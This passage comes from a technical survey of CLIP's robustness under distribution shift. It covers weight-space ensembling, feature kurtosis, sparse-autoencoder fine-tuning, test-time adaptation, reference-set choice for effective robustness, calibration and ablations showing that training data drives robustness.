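where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, for example, $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 0.4. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either original, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no further training.

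The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best CLIP model of 2021 as $\alpha$ varies. The last column shows its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in percentage points, calculated with Andreassen and colleagues' formula.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 77.6 | 5.8 |
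| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 65.4 | −0.1 |

The mixture at $\alpha = 0.5$ beats both original models on ImageNet and on the shifted average. It scores 0.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and 8.3 points higher under shift. The best $\alpha$ for the shifted sets is a little lower, but finding it requires labelled shifted images, which a user may not have. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 as the default, which scores only about half a point below the best $\alpha$ on the shifted average.

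The values in the last column fall steadily even as accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises. By the definitions of Taori and colleagues, WiSE-FT therefore improves on the zero-shot model in relative robustness but not in effective robustness, at least on this set. It recovers only part of the effective robustness that fine-tuning removed.

When the zero-shot and fitted models differ only in their final linear classifier, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their class scores. This helps if the models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is more often right. Wortsman and colleagues found that both conditions held. On ImageNet, the fitted classifier had the larger margin between its top two scores, and when the models disagreed, the averaged model usually gave the fitted classifier's answer. On the shifted sets other than ImageNetV2, it more often gave the zero-shot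 model's answer. Andreassen and colleagues had also noticed that robust models make unusual predictions. For example, zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8% of the ImageNet images that every standard model in their collection got wrong.

This argument doesn't apply directly when fine-tuning has changed the whole encoder, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points usually gives accuracy no better than chance. WiSE-FT apparently works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two models. Wortsman and colleagues observed this high accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, but they regard the reason for it as an open problem.

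A mixture of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models probably beats both only if the zero-shot model is reasonably good. Crabbé and colleagues repeated the procedure with CLIP-style models trained on only 12 to 15 million pairs. Accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets kept rising as the mixture moved from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one, so no mixture did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

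### What changes inside the encoder

Crabbé and colleagues looked for a sign of robustness that does not require shifted test images. They compared 39 models, some robust and some not, and noticed that in many robust encoders a few components of the image vector are far larger than the rest. Researchers had seen such "outlier features" in language models. To detect them, Crabbé and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate:

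$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i^{(n)}-\mu_n}{\sigma_n}\right)^4$$

Here $h_i^{(n)}$ is component $i$ of the vector for image $n$, $d$ is the number of components, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are their mean and standard deviation. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme components raise $K$ sharply. $K$ is 3 when the components are normally distributed.

Non-robust models, including CLIP-style models trained only on ImageNet's images and their captions, had kurtosis near 3. Robust zero-shot models had much higher kurtosis in every network architecture, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet lowered it. The same happened in CoCa, a related model type that also learns to write captions. In the larger of two CoCa models, kurtosis fell from 15.5 to 4.6 and effective robustness from 34 to 21 points. Kurtosis also fell with effective robustness along the WiSE-FT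 path.

High kurtosis is therefore evidence of robustness, but low kurtosis is only weak evidence against it, since the fine-tuned CoCa model kept 21 points with few signs of outliers. The outliers may not cause robustness, as Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, varied training data produce both. They also counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as "street" or "swirly", each encoder represents. Zero-shot CLIP models represented more than fine-tuned ones, but so did some of the non-robust models trained on captioned ImageNet images. The number of concepts seems to depend on training with text and is not a reliable sign of robustness.

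In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changes CLIP's image encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each image vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as a ladder on a fire engine. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the features active in the zero-shot model remained active.

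Their method, SAE-FT, penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express and the activation of features that were inactive for the same image in the zero-shot model. The encoder can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In one example, the zero-shot model mistakes a pirate ship for a schooner, and SAE-FT corrects the error by strengthening the "pirate ship" feature while keeping the "schooner" feature at a lower level. Morelli and colleagues compared SAE-FT with a much simpler penalty on the squared distance between an image's vectors before and after fine-tuning. The table gives results for a mid-sized CLIP model, and the average covers all the shifted sets except ObjectNet.

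| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) | Original features kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 100 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 19 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 43 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 78 |

Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over the simple penalty is marginal. The last three rows also suggest that robustness on these sets does not depend much on how many of the original features a model keeps, since WiSE-FT keeps little more than half as many as SAE-FT and scores almost the same.

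The methods differ more on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, where zero-shot CLIP does badly. On the shifted test images, ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6, SAE-FT 38.1 and WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$ only 30.8, on a measure that weights all species equally. Wortsman and colleagues had reported that WiSE-FT improved the score by 6.2 points on the same benchmark with a larger CLIP model, so the default of 0.5 is not reliable for every model and task.

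Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also make CLIP worse at other tasks. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained a small CLIP model on either satellite images or pet breeds, then tested its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals. The original model scored 60.2%. After full fine-tuning, the satellite models averaged 11.3% and the pet models 8.5%. With LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, the satellite models averaged 45.1% and the pet models 58.0%.

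Earlier comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning had often used different learning rates for each, so Xia ran both at the same four rates with five random seeds each, for a total of 80 runs. LoRA's average on pets still overstates how well it prevents forgetting, because at the lowest rate the model barely learned the breeds (19% accuracy) and so lost little of its earlier ability. But LoRA's best setting reached 91.9% on pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while the best full fine-tuning reached 91.2% and kept only 5.0%.

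Xia also measured attention drift, the change in how widely the encoder spreads its attention over an image. Models whose attention stayed broad kept more of their CIFAR-100 accuracy, with a correlation of 0.61 for the satellite runs and 0.90 for the pet runs. Xia treats attention drift as a description of the change, not its cause, because gentler training would preserve both broad attention and accuracy.

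### Adapting to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model or its predictions to the test images as they arrive, without needing labels. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 such methods in one codebase with a mid-sized CLIP model. A different method worked best for each type of shift.

| Test images | Zero-shot (%) | Best method (%) | What the best method adjusts |
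|---|---|---|---|
| Four natural shifts of ImageNet | 57.2 | TPS, 63.0 | The text vector of each class |
| Ten specialised datasets, such as cars and flowers | 63.8 | OnZeta, 69.4 | Predictions, using estimated class frequencies |
| ImageNet images with noise, blur and similar damage | 25.5 | DeYO, 35.0 | The encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals |

Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each shift changes. Blur and noise disturb the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control. Natural shifts keep ImageNet's classes, so small corrections to the class vectors help. On specialised datasets, methods can learn from earlier test images how the unfamiliar classes are distributed. These explanations are plausible, but the benchmark compares complete methods that differ in several ways, so it cannot isolate which difference produces a result.

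Adapting CLIP with a method poorly suited to the shift can make it much less accurate. On the damaged images, two of the methods scored below 5%, far worse than CLIP without adaptation. Errors can also build up during adaptation. TPT, a popular method, adjusts the prompt to make CLIP's predictions more confident and normally resets it after each image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

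## How the choice of test set changes the result

Most of the effective robustness figures above use ImageNet as the reference test set. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) changed the reference set in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* and found that the apparent advantage of CLIP-style models could disappear or even reverse. Other researchers have found that CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models also depends on the kind of shift and on whether the test measures accuracy or something else.

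### A ranking that reverses

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs with usable English text. They built a second reference set from photographs held out from YFCC-15M and plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on each reference set.

When ImageNetV2 accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the line through the YFCC models lies above the line through the ImageNet models except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models look more robust. When the same models' ImageNetV2 scores are plotted against their accuracy on the YFCC test set, the ImageNet models' line is mostly higher.

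The order reverses because a model tends to score lower on a reference set that differs from its training data. The baseline then predicts a low accuracy on the shifted set, and the model can beat that prediction without being unusually good under shift. Four invented models show the effect (accuracies in per cent):

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | YFCC test set | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
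| A | All of ImageNet | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| B | Part of ImageNet | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| C | All of YFCC-15M | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| D | Part of YFCC-15M | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Which training set appears to give more robustness depends on the test set used to match the models' accuracy. Models B and C have the same ImageNet accuracy, but C, which was trained on YFCC, scores 20 points higher on the shifted set. Models A and D have the same accuracy on the YFCC test set, and A, which was trained on ImageNet, scores 20 points higher than D on the shifted set.

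### Predicting from two accuracies at once

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one reference set for each source of training data. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, the baseline becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

This equation describes a plane, whereas the single-reference baseline was a line. Effective robustness is still the model's accuracy on the shifted set minus the predicted accuracy. For the four invented models, the equation predicts every shifted accuracy correctly when both weights are 0.5 and the offset $b$ is −0.42, so none of them has any effective robustness.

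Shi and colleagues fitted the plane using models trained on ImageNet, on YFCC-15M, on 15 million pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, on subsets as small as 5% of a dataset, and on mixtures of ImageNet with each web source. Each comparison involved more than 100 models. In the table, the first figure in each cell uses ImageNet alone as the reference and the second uses both reference sets. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the fit explains, and effective robustness (ER) is the group's average in percentage points.

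| Shifted set | $R^2$, YFCC comparison | ER of YFCC models | $R^2$, LAION comparison | ER of LAION models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.990 → 0.999 | 1.7 → −0.2 | 0.992 → 0.999 | 1.4 → 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 → 0.965 | 3.4 → 1.1 | 0.216 → 0.982 | 9.5 → −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 → 0.945 | 1.9 → 0.9 | 0.281 → 0.937 | 8.7 → −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 → 0.936 | 3.3 → 1.3 | 0.849 → 0.906 | 4.2 → 1.8 |
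| Average | | 2.6 → 0.8 | | 6.0 → 0.0 |

The change is largest for LAION models on renditions. ImageNet accuracy alone poorly predicts how well a model in this comparison recognises sketches, because LAION models do far better on them than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Adding accuracy on the LAION test set makes the prediction fairly precise. The single-reference figures in the table also understate the original gap, because Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline to all the models together, which puts the ImageNet models below it. Measured between group averages, the LAION models' lead falls from 11.0 points to about zero, and the YFCC models' lead falls from 4.2 points to 0.7.

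Some of this improvement is expected, because a plane is more flexible than a line and a model's training data can largely be identified from its two accuracies. But the plane also predicts the accuracy of models that were not used to fit it. When Shi and colleagues left out the models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, the average error for those models rose only from 1.2 to 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and from 2.0 to 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. They also evaluated vision transformers that OpenCLIP had trained on all of LAION-400M, over 25 times as much data as their own LAION models had. The average effective robustness of these models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 when measured against the plane instead of the line. On ImageNet-R, however, 7.5 of the original 39.8 points remained, so the plane does not explain all of their robustness.

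The choice of reference test set also changes the measured robustness of models trained without captions. Shi and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers' average effective robustness was 2.6 points with CIFAR-10 as the only reference, but 0.04 points with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as references.

### Objections to the second reference set

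Someone who wants to recognise ImageNet's classes in sketches as well as photographs may still prefer the single-reference comparison. If two models are equally accurate on that person's photographs, the comparison estimates how much their accuracy will differ on the sketches, and it doesn't matter to the user whether the better model saw sketches in training. CLIP's 60% on ImageNet-Sketch against the ResNet-101's 25% is therefore just as useful to them despite Shi and colleagues' analysis. Shi and colleagues' measure is better suited to a researcher who wants to know whether the training method generalises unusually well, and by that measure it mostly does not.

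Shi and colleagues recommend using both measures, partly because the two can rank models differently even when the models were trained on the same data. Among their LAION models, those that ranked higher on ImageNetV2 by the two-reference measure tended to rank lower when LAION was the only reference (rank correlation of −0.49).

The labels of the new test sets are another weakness. Software labelled a YFCC photograph if its tags matched exactly one ImageNet class name, and did the same for LAION using the whole caption. Classes with too few matches were removed, leaving 22,550 images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 images in 408 classes for LAION. A caption can name an object that the picture doesn't show, or use a word like "crane" in a different sense from the class name. These errors lower measured accuracy, though perhaps less for models trained on similar text. The close fit suggests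 that the labels are good enough to be informative, but measuring the effect of the errors would require labelling images by hand.

A more basic problem is the assumption that the two reference sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets. A random sample of LAION can include drawings, in which case accuracy on the LAION test set already measures some of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch tests, and controlling for that accuracy removes part of CLIP's lead. The lead would then be real but explained by the training data. The method also requires knowing what a model was trained on, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to the original CLIP. Its results are hard to interpret for WiSE-FT, which averages zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. WiSE-FT models built from LAION models kept 4.7 points of effective robustness on average, but Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from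 this because they cannot define the training distribution of an averaged model.

### Noise, blur and other synthetic shifts

Shi and colleagues tested only natural shifts. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) added synthetic shifts and compared CLIP with ImageNet models with the same type of image encoder. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths. Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of artworks, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. Each table cell gives the ImageNet model's accuracy first and zero-shot CLIP's second, in per cent.

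| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 59.9 | 39.2 / 26.7 | 20.2 / 12.7 | 35.1 / 60.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 50.8 / 40.3 | 30.6 / 17.2 | 44.7 / 69.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 / 68.4 | 60.1 / 43.9 | 36.4 / 25.8 | 50.9 / 77.8 |

(ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers that cut the image into patches of 32 and 16 pixels a side.)

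Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is significantly less robust than ImageNet models to synthetic shifts. Its raw accuracy on them is lower, but these CLIP models already start about 16 points behind on clean images. With the ResNet-50 encoder, CLIP loses 33 points under corruption and the ImageNet model loses 37. With ViT-B/16, each loses about 24. Wang and colleagues also report that effective robustness is comparable. CLIP's advantage therefore seems to disappear on ImageNet-C, whereas on ImageNet-R it finishes about 25 points ahead despite the same 16-point deficit on clean images. Taori and colleagues had already found that robustness to synthetic shifts rarely carried over to natural ones in ImageNet models. The CLIP results show that robustness to natural shifts can also fail to carry over to synthetic ones.

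The benchmark also includes adversarial attacks, which alter images deliberately to cause errors. CLIP was generally more vulnerable to them than the ImageNet models were. Prompts optimised by a search algorithm did not help much against attacks or corruptions, and changed average accuracy on ImageNet-C by less than one point. The weakness therefore probably lies in the image encoder.

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does well on natural shifts because its training data contain similar images, and badly on synthetic shifts because the data lack them. To test this, they removed images from the test sets that closely matched a photograph in YFCC100M. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. This is weak evidence, because YFCC100M covers only a small part of what CLIP trained on, the matching images may have been easier, and CLIP's lead was already smallest on ImageNetV2.

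Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images like those in ImageNet-C. They argue that these corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web data. If so, having such images in its training data did not help CLIP much. Compressed images are common on the web, yet JPEG compression produces the widest gap of the 15 corruptions. With the ResNet-50 encoder, CLIP trails the ImageNet model by 21 points on JPEG-compressed images, compared with 16 on clean ones.

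Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another reduces it to bent vertical lines. To make the LAION-C test set, they applied the distortions at five strengths to images from 16 broad classes. They then tested 58 models. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off among the better models, but scores on LAION-C varied widely. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people who did the same task in a laboratory. By a standard measure of the distance between sets of image vectors, LAION-C is farther from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). But Li and colleagues infer that the distortions are unfamiliar partly from their difficulty, and they had tuned them to be difficult. Many of the web-trained models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results are better evidence about current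 vision models in general than about zero-shot CLIP.

### Pose, size and other single factors

Average accuracy over a test set can hide opposite effects on different kinds of images. To look for such effects, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned ones and 127 ImageNet models on ImageNet-X. ImageNet-X is the ImageNet validation set with extra labels for what is unusual about each image, such as an odd pose or a small object. For each factor, they compared a model's accuracy on the images with that label to the accuracy predicted from its overall score.

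Tu and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet models on ten factors, which they chose because enough images carried each label. Lighting was not among them. The CLIP models did better on six factors: colour, shape, texture, subcategory, unusually large objects and unusually small objects. They did worse on pose and on partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds.

The result for pose seems to conflict with CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet, where objects lie at odd angles. The choice of images probably explains this difference too. The oddly posed objects in ImageNet-X come from ImageNet itself, so a model trained on ImageNet has trained on similar photographs. ObjectNet's photographs are new to both kinds of model and vary in more than pose.

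The strengths of CLIP models also depended on the source of their training data. At the same overall accuracy, models trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's private data did better on pose and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend line, so adding more LAION data raised accuracy without changing these relative strengths. These comparisons are between published models, which can differ in more than their training data.

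Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, extended the study to 84 zero-shot models and to corruptions that depend on a scene's depth, including camera flash and fog that thickens with distance. Among models trained on LAION, accuracy under these corruptions rose faster with ImageNet accuracy for those with convolutional image encoders than for those with vision transformers, and the difference grew as the corruption became more severe.

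### Shape and texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape, while standard ImageNet models rely heavily on texture. Researchers measure this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the share of its correct answers that name the shape. Zero-shot CLIP models had a stronger shape bias than ImageNet models, whether their image encoders were transformers or convolutional networks.

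Fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened the shape bias, but the training method mattered more than the images. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, the shape bias fell from 0.58 to 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, but fell only to 0.56 when Tu and colleagues used the same images with a contrastive loss. They suggest that matching images with text encourages a model to attend to shape. In all seven pairs of fine-tuned models, the one that took larger images had the weaker shape bias, perhaps because larger images make fine texture easier to see.

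Within those seven pairs, a stronger shape bias went with higher accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, which preserves only shape. But zero-shot CLIP has a stronger shape bias than ImageNet models and still scores lower on Stylized ImageNet, even in proportion to its clean accuracy. With ViT-B/32, CLIP keeps 27% of its ImageNet accuracy and the ImageNet model keeps 39%. Classifying by shape when shape and texture conflict evidently differs from recognising shapes well when the texture is strange.

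### Unfamiliar objects and confidence

A classifier in use will meet objects that belong to none of its classes, and ideally it would flag them. With CLIP, the usual method is to convert the similarities between the image and the class names into probabilities and reject the image if the highest probability is too low. Tu and colleagues tested this with ImageNet's classes as the familiar ones and five sets of unfamiliar images, including wild species and textures. Among CLIP models trained on data from the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images. On three of the five sets, models trained on OpenAI's data did better than equally accurate models trained on LAION.

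Detection is still far from reliable. In the 2024 study, a ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-2B, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted 64% of unfamiliar ones. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP is better at rejecting images very different from the listed classes than at rejecting similar ones. When the listed classes were unusual, such as textures, CLIP was very poor at rejecting similar images, and a small ResNet-18 trained on labelled textures did much better.

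A related question is whether a model's confidence can be trusted. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The expected calibration error sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

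A model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in every group of predictions has a calibration error of 0.10. Minderer and others reported in 2021 that CLIP was better calibrated than other models, but they had mainly tested models trained on OpenAI's data. When Tu and colleagues included models trained on other data, the advantage was no longer consistent, and models trained on 80 million LAION images were worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

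Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all of a model's class scores by one number, $T$, before converting them to probabilities. In the opening example, $T = 2$ lowers the probability of the dog photo's own caption from 0.67 to 0.51, but the caption still ranks first, so accuracy does not change. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) chose $T$ for each model on half of the ImageNet validation set, then tested 35 CLIP-style and related models on the other half and on sketches and renditions. The average calibration error of these 35 models fell to 0.05, while that of the ImageNet models rose to 0.15. The correction chosen on ordinary photographs still worked for CLIP on unfamiliar styles, but not for the ImageNet models.

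The correction needs few labelled images. The error stopped falling after 40 to 50, even for tasks with hundreds of classes, and the images could come from a different task, such as CIFAR-10. Computer-generated images also worked. On groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes, calibrating with one computer-generated image per class cut the average error from 0.17 to 0.07.

### Which conclusions depend on the test

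CLIP's higher accuracy on renditions does not depend on the reference set, and both OpenAI and Wang and colleagues found it. Training data affects the results of nearly every test, from pose to the detection of unfamiliar objects. For instance, Tu and colleagues found that replacing LAION-2B with the filtered dataset DFN-2B raised a ViT-B/16 model's average accuracy on ImageNet and six shifted sets from 64% to 70%. The change also improved detection, but not calibration after temperature scaling. CLIP's effective robustness, however, is large only when ImageNet is the sole reference, and its advantage over ImageNet models is mostly limited to natural shifts. It is reliably well calibrated only after rescaling, and the evidence for its shape bias comes mainly from cue-conflict images.

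## Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, tested one at a time

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet model in several ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference makes CLIP more robust. Fang and colleagues tried to separate five of them: the number of training images, the source of the images, the use of language in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They left out the type and size of the image encoder because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither affected the robustness of OpenAI's models. They concluded that the source of the images explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. They used ImageNet as the only reference test set, so their figures are subject to the objection that Shi and colleagues later raised.

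### Training set size, prompts and the contrastive loss

To assess training set size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier evidence, including Taori and colleagues' finding that randomly shrinking a training set does not change effective robustness. Those training sets were much smaller than CLIP's, but the LAION models that Tu and colleagues later compared show a similar pattern.

To test the effect of prompts, Fang and colleagues changed only the text that a single trained CLIP model uses to build its classifier. In over a hundred runs, they varied the templates (OpenAI's, none, or random words around the class name), the number of templates, the source of the class names and the number of synonyms. The wording had a large effect on accuracy. Some prompts also raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses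 has the same effect.

Guessing has this effect because a guess is about as likely to be right on a shifted image as on an ordinary one. If a standard model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2 guesses on half the images, its accuracies fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. A standard model that scores 37.5% on ImageNet would be expected to score only about 28% on ImageNetV2, so the guessing model appears to have nearly 4 points of effective robustness.

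This experiment rules out particular wordings as the cause, but not the use of text itself. Every version still built its classifier from class names, and the few-shot results of Radford and colleagues suggest that doing so adds some robustness.

Contrastive losses can also be used on images without text. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar vectors and different photographs dissimilar ones. Fang and colleagues compared several image-only methods, all pre-trained on ImageNet's images, and found little or no effective robustness. MAE, which is not contrastive and learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did better than the others but was still much less robust than CLIP. They could not explain MAE's result.

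### The same images with captions and with labels

ImageNet's photographs normally come with only a class label. To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the text the photographers wrote. They used an older release of ImageNet that lists the web addresses of 14 million images, many of them on Flickr. They kept the Flickr images that belong to the standard training set, collected each one's title, description and tags, and removed profane text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, more than a third of ImageNet's training set. The text contains the image's class name in 94% of cases.

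Since every image has both a caption and a label, one model can learn from the captions and another from the labels of exactly the same images. The caption-trained model should lie above the line of the label-trained models if captions make models more robust, and on that line if only the images matter.

Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on the captions. They also trained its image encoder, with a linear classifier on top, on the labels. They repeated both kinds of training on subsets of the images to get models of different accuracy. The table compares the model trained on all the captions with the two label-trained models closest to it in ImageNet accuracy (all figures in per cent).

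| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

A label-trained model with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would fall about halfway between the last two rows. The caption-trained model scores about 2 points higher than this estimate on ObjectNet and 1 to 1.5 points lower on the other three sets. These differences are tiny compared with the robustness of OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model, which scores about 60% on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, whereas the caption-trained model is only a third as accurate on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet.

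The captions were also worse training data than the labels. The label-trained model reached 48.7% on ImageNet when trained on all the images. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", the contrastive model reached 50.5%, so the contrastive loss had not been limiting its accuracy. This model was no more robust than the label-trained one.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a new image encoder and the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. With the text encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

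The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the caption-trained and label-trained models were trained with different optimisers and for different numbers of passes through the data. All of these models are also weak by current standards. But neither problem would easily hide an advantage as large as that of OpenAI's models.

### Taking the captions out of YFCC-15M

ImageNet-Captions adds language to images that do not make a model robust. Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, the set of Flickr photographs with English text. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M with its text lie above the ImageNet line. If their robustness comes from the captions, it should disappear when the captions are removed.

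The replacement for CLIP was a vision transformer that other researchers had pre-trained with SimCLR on YFCC-15M's images alone. To turn it into a classifier, Fang and colleagues searched each image's title and description for ImageNet's class names and their synonyms. They labeled the images whose text matched exactly one class and discarded the rest. This left 1.7 million images, 11% of the dataset, in 953 of the 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned the network on these labels for a single pass, because further passes lowered accuracy.

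| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average of shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then matched labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under distribution shift, and their effective robustness is similar. The second model still depends on captions for its labels, but it has no text encoder. On this evidence, language makes CLIP robust only indirectly, by letting researchers train on a huge variety of unlabelled web images.

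Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution, although they did not measure diversity. They found that YFCC's images produce more robustness than ImageNet's, but did not identify which property of the images is responsible. Later studies investigated this by removing selected images.

### Six web sources and their mixtures

If the source of the images matters, some sources should produce more robust models than others. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six datasets: YFCC (Flickr), LAION and Conceptual Captions (general web pages), RedCaps (Reddit), Shutterstock (stock photos), and WIT (Wikipedia).

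No data source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R, while all six sources followed the same line on ImageNetV2. Wikipedia's image-text pairs were not consistently better than barely filtered web data, so careful curation did not guarantee robustness.

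One might hope that a mixture would combine the strengths of its sources. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, the models fell between those trained on 15 million pairs from either source. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the half-and-half mixture, so adding YFCC to LAION lowered effective robustness on ImageNet-R even though no LAION data had been removed. (Accuracy can still rise in such a case, because a larger dataset moves a model further along its line.)

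Nguyen and colleagues reproduce this behaviour in a simple mathematical model with two classes and a linear classifier. Let $\theta$ be the direction in which the two classes differ in the training data, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the corresponding directions in the reference and shifted test sets. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test set. For large datasets,

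$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

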